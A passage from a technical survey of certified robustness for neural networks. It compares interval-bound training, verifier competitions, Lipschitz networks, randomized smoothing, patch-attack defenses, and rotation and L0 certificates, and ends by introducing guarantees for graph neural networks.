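- SABR finds an adversarial example and computes intervals over a small box around it instead of over the whole perturbation set.
- TAPS trains the first part of the network with intervals and the rest with an attack.
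- MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the error under attack and the error that the intervals allow.
- CC-DIST and AD-CERT also make the network imitate an adversarially trained teacher. CC-DIST copies the teacher's internal features, and AD-CERT copies its output probabilities.

In Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT, the student network receives an attacked image and is trained to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives for the clean one. The training loss also includes the interval error, with a small weight. If the teacher gives the right label 80% and a rival 5%, the student's score for the right label should exceed its score for the rival by ln(80/5), or about 2.8. Ordinary adversarial training has no such target, so a larger lead always lowers the loss. Melis and colleagues suggest that the teacher's targets make the objective smoother.

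With these mixed objectives, the training loss no longer bounds the worst-case error, but the certificates remain valid because a verifier checks every test image after training. The table gives CIFAR-10 results from the comparison by Melis and colleagues, who used published figures for the other methods.

| Method | Accuracy, trained for 2/255 | Certified at 2/255 | Accuracy, trained for 8/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
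|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| TAPS or STAPS (a variant) | 77.05% | 64.21% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, the methods that combine intervals with attacks certify 7.6 to 9.1 percentage points more than IBP. At 8/255, AD-CERT certifies only 0.56 points more than IBP, about the size of the sampling error for 10,000 test images. SortNet, an L-infinity Lipschitz network without ReLUs, has the best result at 8/255.

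When Melis and colleagues retrained AD-CERT and CC-DIST with the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 5.4 points higher. Its advantage over the published CC-DIST result is 0.48 points. They acknowledge that tuning CC-DIST further might narrow the gap in their own comparison.

A better verifier would hardly help AD-CERT at 8/255. AD-CERT classified 36.69% of images correctly under AutoAttack, and α,β-CROWN certified 35.84%, so fewer than 1% of the images are undecided. Certifying many more would require a network that is robust on more images. The teacher classified 42.0% correctly under attack, so there is some room for improvement. It also classified 73.55% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 53.69% for AD-CERT.

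### The sizes of network that verifiers can check

An annual competition tests verification tools on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Each problem asks whether a stated property holds for every input in a given region, and a tool can solve it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 30 sets. In 2026 α,β-CROWN came first, solving 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second with 92%.

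| Problem set | Parameters in the network | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Image generator with a discriminator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

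The table shows that the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The image generators are large, but only five inputs can vary, so a tool can divide the input region into small pieces. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved the property in all 18 of the VGG-16 problems. In some of these the attacker can change only one pixel, and in others every pixel. The VGG-16 set dates from 2022, so the competition's largest network has not grown since then. Two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, but α,β-CROWN solved only 61.5% of their problems.

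These percentages are not certified accuracies, because for the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet classifiers the α,β-CROWN team removed the images that a basic linear relaxation could already certify and kept some that have adversarial examples. A set of networks trained with MTL-IBP gives a better idea of the limits. Konstantin Kaulen, who contributed the set, ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a timeout of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out, using more than 800 hours of computing without producing an answer.

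| CIFAR-10 network | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider version | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Seven-layer network | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wider version | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

The seven-layer network's certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255 is higher than the best figure in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, although it comes from the older MTL-IBP method. The wider version's is lower at that radius, but this may only reflect the verifier's time limit. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, while the smaller network's is between 66.0% and 72.6%. A more robust network can therefore score lower if the verifier runs out of time.

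Verifiers also contain bugs, so the user of a deterministic certificate still has to trust the program that produced it. The organisers found at least one incorrect answer or invalid counterexample in eight of the 13 tools. Even α,β-CROWN had one, in a set of problems that its own developers had designed to expose false proofs. Those problems hide counterexamples where ordinary attacks would not find them.

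### From a score margin to a radius

Lipschitz certificates avoid the search for each input. Suppose a network turns an input into a list of label scores, and its Lipschitz constant in the L2 norm is L. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the list of scores moves by at most Lr. That movement does the most damage when it lowers the leading score and raises the strongest rival's by the same amount. Each of the two scores then changes by Lr/√2, because 2 × (Lr/√2)² = (Lr)², and the lead shrinks by √2·Lr. The prediction therefore stays the same as long as

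r < (leading score − strongest rival's score) / (√2·L).

If the two highest scores are 3.0 and 1.6 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.99. The network computes these scores anyway, so once L is known, certifying an input takes one evaluation. Brau and colleagues call this the least computation currently known for such a guarantee. The bound applies to all inputs, so there is no need to search around each image.

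A useful value of L is hard to find. A change in the input can grow at each layer, so multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound for the whole network. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and for ReLU it is 1. The product is often far too large. In the network that computes the absolute value of x, both linear layers have a constant of √2, so the product is 2, although the output never changes faster than the input. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a million, and a lead of 14 would then certify a radius of only 0.00001.

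Overestimating the Lipschitz constant L keeps the certificate valid but shrinks the radius. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that earlier papers gave a constant of 1 for both sigmoid and softmax, when the exact values are ¼ and ½. Scaling up the scores does not enlarge the radius, because multiplying all of them by ten also multiplies L by ten. The network has to learn to give the top score a large lead over the others while L stays fixed, usually at 1.

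### Layers that preserve length

A linear layer with weight matrix W has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 if WᵀW is the identity matrix, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. For any two inputs x and y, the squared distance between the outputs is (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y), which then equals the squared distance between x and y. A square matrix with this property is called orthogonal, and it rotates or reflects its input.

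A layer could also have a constant of 1 by preserving length in one direction and shrinking all the others. The certificate would still be valid, but the shrinking would reduce the leads between labels without reducing L. Brau and colleagues describe the ideal case for two labels, in which the difference between the scores changes at the fastest permitted rate all the way to the decision boundary. The certified radius then equals the true distance to the boundary. Orthogonal layers help a network get closer to this ideal.

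An ordinary training step changes every weight a little and destroys orthogonality. Several methods restore it by training an unrestricted matrix and converting it into an orthogonal one each time. One starts from a skew-symmetric matrix B, in which every entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, and computes

exp(B) = I + B + B²/2 + B³/6 + …,

which is always orthogonal. For a two-by-two B with entries −t and t off the diagonal, the result is a rotation by the angle t. The Cayley transform, (I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹, turns the same matrix into a rotation by 2·arctan(t/2). Björck's method instead moves a matrix step by step towards the nearest orthogonal one. These conversions make large networks expensive to train, and earlier Lipschitz networks mostly had tens of millions of parameters, or a few hundred million.

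### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids most of this computation. It keeps the matrix orthogonal throughout training by multiplying it at each step by exp(A), where A is a small skew-symmetric matrix that depends on the training error. Because A is small, the first few terms of the series for exp(A) are accurate enough. If the size of A is below 0.05, the series is cut off after A²/2, and the next term is at most about 0.00002. After each pass through the training data, the method replaces the matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

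The rest of the network also has to preserve distances. A ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero and so loses the differences between them. LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of three quarters of the numbers at each layer and leaves the rest unchanged. Most image networks combine information from neighbouring pixels using convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position. Hu and colleagues prove that shifting the image is a distance-preserving convolution, and state that on a single channel the only others are shifts combined with a change of sign.

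That statement is too strong, because on a row of four pixels whose ends join up, a convolution with the weights ½, ½, ½ and −½ also preserves every distance. The statement holds for grids up to half the width of the image, which covers the usual sizes, and the error does not affect the certificate. LipNeXt shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, split equally among the four directions. Without the shifts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

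Hu and colleagues scaled this design to about two billion parameters. They trained separate networks for L2 radii of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 1.0. The table shows the ImageNet results.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy, trained for 0.14 | Certified at 0.14 | Accuracy, trained for 1.0 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
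| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 1.0, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8.2 percentage points higher than that of LiResNet, the only earlier model compared at that radius, but LiResNet has about a fortieth of the parameters. At radius 0.14, LipNeXt leads the best earlier network trained without extra data by 3.6 points. BRONet, with less than a twentieth of LipNeXt's parameters, comes within 0.5 points when it also trains on images generated by a diffusion model. LipNeXt did not use such images on ImageNet, so the table does not show how much they would improve its results.

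Size clearly helps within the LipNeXt design. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues widened the layers in four steps, each roughly doubling the number of parameters. Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, by 1.6 to 2.0 points at each step, without levelling off. Adding layers helped only up to 64. The two-billion-parameter network took 17.8 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. Part of LipNeXt's speed for its size comes from using bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits, which Hu and colleagues found unstable for LiResNet.

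The certificate assumes that the final matrices are exactly orthogonal. If rounding left each of 100 successive multiplications with a Lipschitz constant of 1.001 instead of 1, the constant of the whole network could reach 1.1, and the stated radii would be about a tenth too large. An operator can correct for this by bounding the constant of each stored matrix and using the product of these bounds in the formula. Rounding in the network's own calculations would still need a separate check.

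### Deterministic certificates compared with smoothing

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies many more images at both radii. The table combines the LipNeXt results with smoothing figures from Zargarbashi and colleagues at radius 0.14 and from Cohen and colleagues at radius 1.0.

| L2 radius | Method | Certified accuracy | Network evaluations per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | LipNeXt | 41.2% | 1 | Deterministic |
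| 0.14 | Smoothing | 56.1% | 2,000 | Probabilistic |
| 1.0 | LipNeXt | 22.4% | 1 | Deterministic |
| 1.0 | Smoothing | 37% | 100,100 | Probabilistic |

The smoothing figure at radius 1.0 comes from 2019, and splitting the image into two halves has since raised it to 44.1%. Smoothing with the diffusion denoiser of Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. Every image certified at 0.5 is also certified at 0.14, so that system certifies at least 71% at 0.14, a larger share than LipNeXt classifies correctly without any attack. The studies used different test images and training data, but the gaps are too wide for sampling error to explain.

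LipNeXt takes much less computation to use than smoothing. Its largest network has about 80 times as many parameters as the one that Cohen and colleagues smoothed. Even if each evaluation takes several hundred times as much computation, certifying an input with LipNeXt still takes a small fraction of the computation needed to evaluate 100,000 noisy copies. LipNeXt also needs only one evaluation to make a prediction, while a smoothed classifier needs a vote over noisy copies each time. Smoothing requires less training because it can use an existing network, whereas a Lipschitz network needs its own architecture and must be trained from the start.

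Smoothing can make sampling errors very rare with little loss of certified radius, although it cannot eliminate them. In the earlier example, where a label wins 90,300 of 100,000 votes at σ = 0.5, reducing the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the certified radius from about 0.641 to 0.637, with the same number of copies. The largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify falls from 1.91 to about 1.82. Hu and colleagues argue that a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for critical security uses, but they overstate the need for more noisy copies to reduce that chance.

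The deterministic methods do better than smoothing against changes to every pixel of a small image. To cover a change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image, smoothing needs an L2 radius of 1.74. At about that radius, the standard smoothing method certified at most 17% of images in the 2022 comparison by Li and colleagues. Against the same attack, AD-CERT certifies 35.84% and SortNet 40.39%. These two methods only have to certify the cube of permitted changes, while smoothing has to certify the L2 ball that encloses it, which also contains large changes to single pixels. None of the bound-propagation results above shows this advantage on full-size ImageNet.

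### What larger networks have gained

Larger Lipschitz networks certify more images, but these comparisons still use the same radii, and the gains are greatest at the smallest ones. When Hu and colleagues increased LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose by 2.0 points at 36/255 but fell by 2.6 points at 108/255. They attribute such falls to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images added to the training data, going from 256 million to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy by 2.5 points at 36/255 and 0.9 at 108/255. Training for a larger radius also lowers accuracy. The two-billion-parameter network has an accuracy of 57.0% when trained for radius 0.14 and 41.0% when trained for 1.0.

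The networks have grown, but their certificates cover the same kind of change as before. LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, still certifies an L2 ball. At radius 1.0, that ball excludes even a change of one brightness level in every value of an ImageNet photograph.

Verifiers based on bound propagation accept other perturbation sets, but only those that can be described as ranges or constraints on the input. One problem set in the 2026 competition does this for a camera moving through a room. Its ranges run from the lowest to the highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and the verifier must consider every image within them. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems in this set, for movements on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

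## Guarantees built for patches, rotations and other structured image changes

A certificate for a structured image change can cover every position of a patch or every angle of a rotation, without covering all the other ways an image's 150,528 colour values could change by the same L2 distance. A 32-by-32-pixel sticker can turn 3,072 of those values from black to white, an L2 distance of about 55, while Gaussian smoothing certifies few ImageNet photographs even at radius 3. But the sticker covers only 2% of a 224-by-224 photograph and has only 37,249 possible positions. A rotation alters nearly every pixel, but is fully described by one number, its angle.

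### Counting the strips that a patch can reach

In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) hide all but one vertical strip of the image and use a network to classify that strip. They repeat this with the strip starting at every column, wrapping around at the edge, so an image 224 pixels wide gives 224 votes. They return the label with the most votes.

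Suppose the strips are 19 pixels wide and the patch is 32 pixels wide. A strip overlaps the patch only if it starts in one of the patch's 32 columns or in the 18 columns to their left, so the attacker can influence at most 50 votes. The other 174 strips contain no altered pixels. At worst, each of the 50 votes switches from the leading label to the same rival, and each switch cuts the lead by two. A lead of more than 100 votes therefore guarantees that the prediction cannot change, whatever the patch contains and wherever it is placed.

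The method developed from ablation smoothing, which classifies an image using only a few randomly scattered pixels. Scattered pixels work poorly against a patch. Four random pixels from an 8-by-8 image have a 46% chance of overlapping a given 3-by-3 patch, compared with 25% for a randomly placed 2-by-2 block. The block is also easier to recognise.

There are also few enough strips to check them all, so the certificate is deterministic. A CIFAR-10 image needs 32 network evaluations, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for random ablation. Against a 5-by-5 patch, counting every strip instead of sampling them raised certified accuracy on validation images from 50.4% to 57.4%. On the test images, Levine and Feizi's method reached 57.6%, compared with 30.3% for an earlier defence based on interval bound propagation.

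On ImageNet, the strips show too little of the picture. With strips 25 pixels wide and a 42-by-42 patch, the system classified 44.6% of unaltered images correctly and certified 13.9%. Newer smoothing methods that use vision transformers do much better. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists three with certified accuracies of 38.3% to 41.4% against a 32-by-32 patch, but their accuracy on unaltered images is still only 69% to 71%.

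### Masking the image twice

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does the reverse, hiding one region at a time and classifying the rest of the image. If a mask covers the whole patch, the remaining image is clean. But the defender doesn't know which mask that is, and an attacker who knows the defence can design the patch to manipulate the predictions under all the other masks. *PatchCleanser* uses a second round of masking to decide which prediction to accept.

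The masks have to be larger than the patch, or covering every position would take tens of thousands of them. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, masks of width p + s − 1 cover every possible position of a patch of width p. With a 32-pixel patch and six mask positions along each side of the image, s is 33 and each mask is 64 pixels wide. The 36 masks can be applied singly or in pairs in 666 ways. A clean image is certified if the network labels all 666 masked versions correctly.

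At prediction time the system works on an image that may contain a patch:

1. It classifies the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, it returns that label. They cannot agree on a wrong label for a certified image, because at least one mask hides the patch and gives the right answer.
2. If the answers differ, it takes each mask that disagreed with the majority and adds every possible second mask. If the label never changes, it returns that label. A wrong label cannot pass this test, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back the correct label.
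3. If no minority label passes, it returns the majority label. That label cannot be wrong either. If it were, the mask that hides the patch would be in the minority, and its correct label would have passed the second step.

The proof holds for any network design, so the defender can use the most accurate classifier available. With a vision transformer, Xiang and colleagues reached 83.9% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defence. Their certified accuracy was 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the image. Certified accuracy falls slowly as the patch grows, to 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for one of 112 by 112, a quarter of the image.

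Certification fails when two masks hide so much of an image that the network misclassifies it, so training on masked images helps. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) train on the masks that most impair the network's predictions. They find the worst single mask, then the worst second mask to add to it, which takes 71 evaluations per image instead of 666. This raised certified accuracy against a patch covering 3% of the image from 58.1% to 62.3%.

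The table gives ImageNet results against a 2% patch, taken from several papers that used different networks. PatchCURE is a later masking method designed to need less computation.

| Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical strips | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| Smoothing with vision transformers | 69.3–71.4% | 38.3–41.4% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| Double masking | 83.9% | 62.1% |
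| Double masking, trained on the worst masks | 82.4% | 64.9% |

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, 75.5%, with a single round of masking, but its proof has a gap. The masks are arranged so that at least k of them, six in the main experiments, hide any possible patch. If the answers disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the system returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label. The paper proves that the masks cover every patch k times, but not that this vote returns the right label. Suppose six masks hide the patch and give the correct label, and the attacker designs the patch so that one more masked image also gets the correct label while all the others get the same wrong one. The correct label then appears seven times, so the rule for exactly six does not apply and the system returns the wrong majority label. 64.9% is the safer figure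 to quote until someone rules out such patches.

Guaranteeing a warning is easier than guaranteeing a correct label. Xiang and colleagues tested a detection method with the same masks and certified that, for 74.3% of images, any successful patch would trigger a warning. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a detector that certifies almost every image it classifies correctly. But an attacker can trigger the warning at will, which is a problem for a car with no driver to take over.

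### Other shapes, second stickers and road signs

The defender has to assume a maximum patch size. If the masks are built for a 32-pixel patch, no mask fully covers a 33-pixel patch at some positions, and the proof fails there. The guarantee also depends on the patch's shape. Xiang and colleagues showed that six mask shapes are enough to cover every rectangular patch containing at most 1% of the pixels, from a thin line across the whole picture to a 22-by-22 square. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 68.2% for a square patch covering 1% of the image and 49.8% for any rectangular patch covering 1%.

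Two patches are harder to certify against than one patch of the same total area. The defender needs two masks at a time to hide both patches, and the second round of masking adds two more, so the network must recognise the object behind four masks. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two squares that each covered 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against one square that covered 2%.

Unlike images of road signs, the images in these tests usually show a large object that is still recognisable when part of it is hidden. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied double masking to German road signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Two normally trained networks classified 98% and 99% of the signs correctly without the defence, but double masking certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of them. A single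 mask over the centre of the sign raised one network's error rate to between 50% and 59%, because speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look alike once the digits are hidden. With that network, double masking certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

Training on images partly covered by the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the centre, raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%. These figures come from 2,000 images and one training run per setting. To achieve them, the network has to identify the speed limit from whatever fragments or other cues remain when most of the number is covered. Those cues were enough under all 666 maskings of each certified image, but they may be less reliable on signs unlike those in the dataset.

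### Images that arrive already patched

Certified accuracy is measured on clean, labelled test images. A deployed system may receive an image that already has a patch on it, and its operator wants to know whether the predicted label is correct for the image without the patch.

Like an L2 certificate, the strip method can prove that the original image would have got the same label as the received one, provided the attacker stayed within the assumed limit of one patch. A lead of more than 100 votes on the received image is enough to prove this.

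Zhou and colleagues prove that double masking cannot give this guarantee in its original form. Suppose a patch makes the undefended network label a dog as a cat. When one of the masks hides the patch, the network answers "dog", so the masked answers don't all match the answer for the whole image, and the certification test fails. The system still returns the right label, but the operator has no guarantee that it is right.

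MRCert fixes this by using up to four masks. It looks for a mask after which adding any three more cannot change the label. If it finds one, no additional patch could change the label. The original image differs from the received one by only one patch, so it must get the same label. In a test of real attacks with 16-by-16 patches on ImageNet, MRCert certified 35.1% of the images that had fooled the undefended network, while PatchCURE certified none.

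The extra masks reduce the number of images that qualify. Against a 32-by-32 patch, MRCert certified 39.5% of clean images, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE. Only 15.6% of images had MRCert's further guarantee that every patched version would also be certified. The smoothing method in the same comparison reached 12.1%.

### A few pixels anywhere in the image

In an L0 attack, the attacker can change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image by any amount. A patch attack is a special case in which those pixels must all lie within one square. Without that restriction, the attacker has far more sets of pixels to choose from. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels, and an attacker can choose four of them in 15.6 billion ways.

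Bound propagation works poorly on these sets because they are not convex: a straight line between two permitted images can leave the set. If an attacker may change one pixel of a two-pixel black image, (0, 0), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both permitted, but their midpoint, (½, ½), is not, because it changes both pixels. A verifier that allows a range for each pixel would have to let every pixel vary from black to white, since the attacker could change any one of them, and so would check every possible image.

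In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) worked out the smallest convex set that contains every image an attacker can produce by changing at most t pixels. They measure each pixel's change as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. The set consists of all images within the normal brightness range whose fractions add up to at most t.

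A verifier doesn't need to construct this set. Bound propagation only needs the minimum and maximum of a weighted sum of the pixels, and a weighted sum has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. To find the minimum, the verifier calculates how much each pixel could lower the sum on its own, then subtracts the t largest reductions from the sum's original value. In one of the paper's examples, the sum is 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, its value for the original input is 3.95, and each entry can range from −1 to 1. The three entries could lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55. If the attacker may change two of them, the minimum is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. If all three can change, the minimum is −12.

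A simpler convex set that omits the brightness limits has almost the same volume in high dimensions but gives much worse bounds. At its corners, the whole budget is spent on one pixel, so the bound in the example is 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15.

The exact bounds on weighted sums are too loose to certify most networks on their own, because relaxing the ReLUs still introduces errors. Even for changes to a single pixel, they certified no images on the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. On five MNIST networks, they certified between 0 and 94 of the first 100 test images, although each network was robust on at least 93 of them.

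The new bounds are mainly used to speed up CoVerD, a complete verifier that divides the pixels into overlapping groups so that every possible choice of t pixels falls inside some group. Tighter bounds let CoVerD handle larger groups, so it needs fewer of them. On its hardest benchmarks, the new bounds cut the running time by a factor of 1.24 to 7.07, with a geometric mean of 3.16, but they don't increase the number of pixels certified. Some images in these benchmarks still take hours on eight processors, even though the networks are much smaller than those used on ImageNet.

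### Brightness, contrast and blur

Smoothing can also randomise the transformation instead of the pixels. Suppose a defender makes many copies of a photograph and adds a random amount to the brightness of each whole copy, drawn from a Gaussian with σ = 0.3 on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. An attacker who brightens the photograph by b only moves the centre of that one-dimensional distribution. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues then applies to the brightness offset in place of the image, and the label holds as long as

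|b| < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If the label wins 90% of the votes, b can be as large as 0.38, which is a change of 98 brightness levels in every pixel value. On an ImageNet photograph, that change has an L2 length of 149. The calculation assumes that no value is cut off at black or white, because the original brightness would then be lost.

The argument works only if applying two changes in a row is equivalent to applying one change whose parameter is the sum of theirs. Brightness offsets add. Contrast factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the defender draws the logarithm at random. For Gaussian blur, the squared widths add, except for effects at the image's edges. Blur can only increase, so the defender draws the squared width from a distribution without negative values, such as the exponential. If the mean of that distribution is w, the worst-case argument certifies any added blur with a squared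 width below w·ln(1/(2 − 2p_A)). With 90% of the votes, this limit is about 1.6w.

### Rotation and the positions between pixels

Rotations would fit this scheme if images were continuous. On a grid of pixels, a rotated point usually lands between grid positions, so the program blends neighbouring values to fill in the new image. Rotating twice blends the values twice, so the result differs from a single rotation by the total angle.

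Two half-pixel shifts of an image can give a different result from one whole-pixel shift. Moving the row (0, 9, 0, 0) half a pixel to the right gives (0, 4.5, 4.5, 0), and moving it another half pixel gives (0, 2.25, 4.5, 2.25), whereas a single whole-pixel shift gives (0, 0, 9, 0). Random half-pixel shifts of an image that an attacker has already shifted therefore produce different images from random shifts of the original, and the overlap that the smoothing proof requires is lost.

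Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), which Li, Weber and colleagues published in 2021, gets around this by returning to the L2 norm for small steps. It rotates the image by many closely spaced angles and certifies each version with Gaussian noise. It then bounds the L2 distance the image can move between neighbouring angles. If every certified radius is larger than the distance to the farthest rotated image it has to cover, the certified balls together contain every rotated image in the range. For example, if the image moves by at most 50 per degree and every radius is above 0.5, angles 0.02 degrees apart are close enough, and a range of ±30 degrees needs about 3,000 of them. TSS certified 30.4% of ImageNet images against all rotations of up to 30 degrees.

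DeepG, a deterministic method that Balunović, Baader and colleagues published in 2019, prepares rotations for bound propagation. It bounds each pixel's value from above and below by linear functions of the rotation angle. It fits these lines to sampled angles, calculates how far the true value could stray beyond them between samples, and moves them outwards by that amount. Because the bounds for every pixel depend on the same angle, they preserve information about how pixels change together, which a separate range for each pixel would lose. For example, if an edge moves across two pixels, one might brighten from 0 to 1 while the other darkens from 1 to 0. Separate ranges would allow both pixels to be white at once, which the linear bounds rule out.

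The lines are close to the true values only over a small range of angles, so a verifier has to split a large range into pieces and check each one. The network is then the main limit, because the bounds still loosen as they pass through its layers.

Some distortions have no simple parameter but still move brightness in a limited way. The Wasserstein distance measures how much brightness has to move and how far. In the row (0, 9, 0, 0), moving the spot one place to the right gives a distance of 9, and moving it two places gives 18. The spot can't be erased, because the total brightness has to stay the same. Levine and Feizi had earlier adapted smoothing to this distance by adding random flows of brightness between neighbouring pixels, with the size of a flow measured in the L1 norm. The distance suits small local distortions, because shifting a whole photograph by just one pixel gives a distance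 equal to its total brightness.

### Combined and unforeseen changes

Each of these certificates covers one family of changes. If an image is certified for rotations of up to 10 degrees and separately for brightness changes of up to 50 levels, neither certificate covers an image that is both rotated and brightened. The brightness certificate applies to the unrotated image, and the rotated image is a different input with different votes. A certificate for uniform brightness changes also does not cover the Shadow Attack, which lightens some areas of the image and darkens others.

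A patch certificate can fail because of a change outside the patch that nobody would regard as an attack. The double-masking proof requires that, once a mask covers the patch, the rest of the image is identical to the clean image. If a bright sticker also makes the camera shorten its exposure, every pixel outside the sticker changes slightly and the proof no longer applies, although the prediction may well stay the same. Defending against one family of changes can also reduce robustness to another. When Levine and Feizi attacked their strip classifier with small changes to every pixel, its accuracy fell somewhat below that of an undefended network under the same attack.

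Guarantees exist for some combinations of image changes. For a rotation followed by an L2 perturbation, the defender can use the TSS construction and reserve part of each certified radius for the perturbation. If the radius is 0.5 at every sampled angle and covering the gaps between angles takes 0.3, the remaining 0.2 covers any L2 perturbation of norm up to 0.2. Smoothing can also certify brightness and contrast together by sampling both parameters from a joint distribution. Deterministic methods can bound several parameters together by dividing each parameter's range into pieces, but they then have to check every combination of pieces. With 100 pieces per parameter, a rotation takes 100 checks, and a combination of rotation, scaling, brightness and contrast takes 100 million.

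Patches can be combined with small changes elsewhere in a similar way. If each of the 666 masked images is certified for an L2 radius of 0.5, the double-masking proof still holds when the attacker adds a patch and changes the rest of the image by up to 0.5. With Gaussian smoothing at 100,000 noisy copies per certificate, this would take about 67 million network evaluations for one photograph. A Lipschitz network would need only 666, but it would have to recognise the object behind two masks with a large enough lead in every case.

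## Guarantees for graph neural networks

The graph neural network that Zügner and colleagues attacked on Cora-ML labels a paper partly from its neighbours, using a procedure called message passing. Each node starts with its own features, such as the words in an abstract. In each layer, it combines the values of the nodes it links to, often by averaging, and uses the result to update its own. After two layers, a node's values depend on everything within two links of it. The network then predicts a label for every node, or pools the values of all the nodes to predict one label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations.

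An attacker can add or remove links in a graph, alter the features of existing nodes, and insert or delete nodes. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a fake account on a social network, which can follow other users, edit its own profile and create more fake accounts. Message passing carries each change to other nodes, so an attacker can affect the prediction for a node without changing that node.

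### Noise that keeps the graph recognisable

A program usually stores links in an adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Gaussian noise would turn these entries into values such as 0.37 or −1.2, which represent neither a link nor its absence. Randomly flipping entries between 0 and 1 avoids this problem.

Flipping every entry with the same probability destroys the graph, because real graphs have very few links for their size. Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs of papers, of which only 7,981 are linked. Flipping 1% of the pairs adds about 39,000 false links, giving each paper an average of 28 false neighbours, compared with about six real ones. Even this much noise supports only a weak guarantee, because certifying a single changed link would require the network to return the same label on about 99.5% of the noisy copies.

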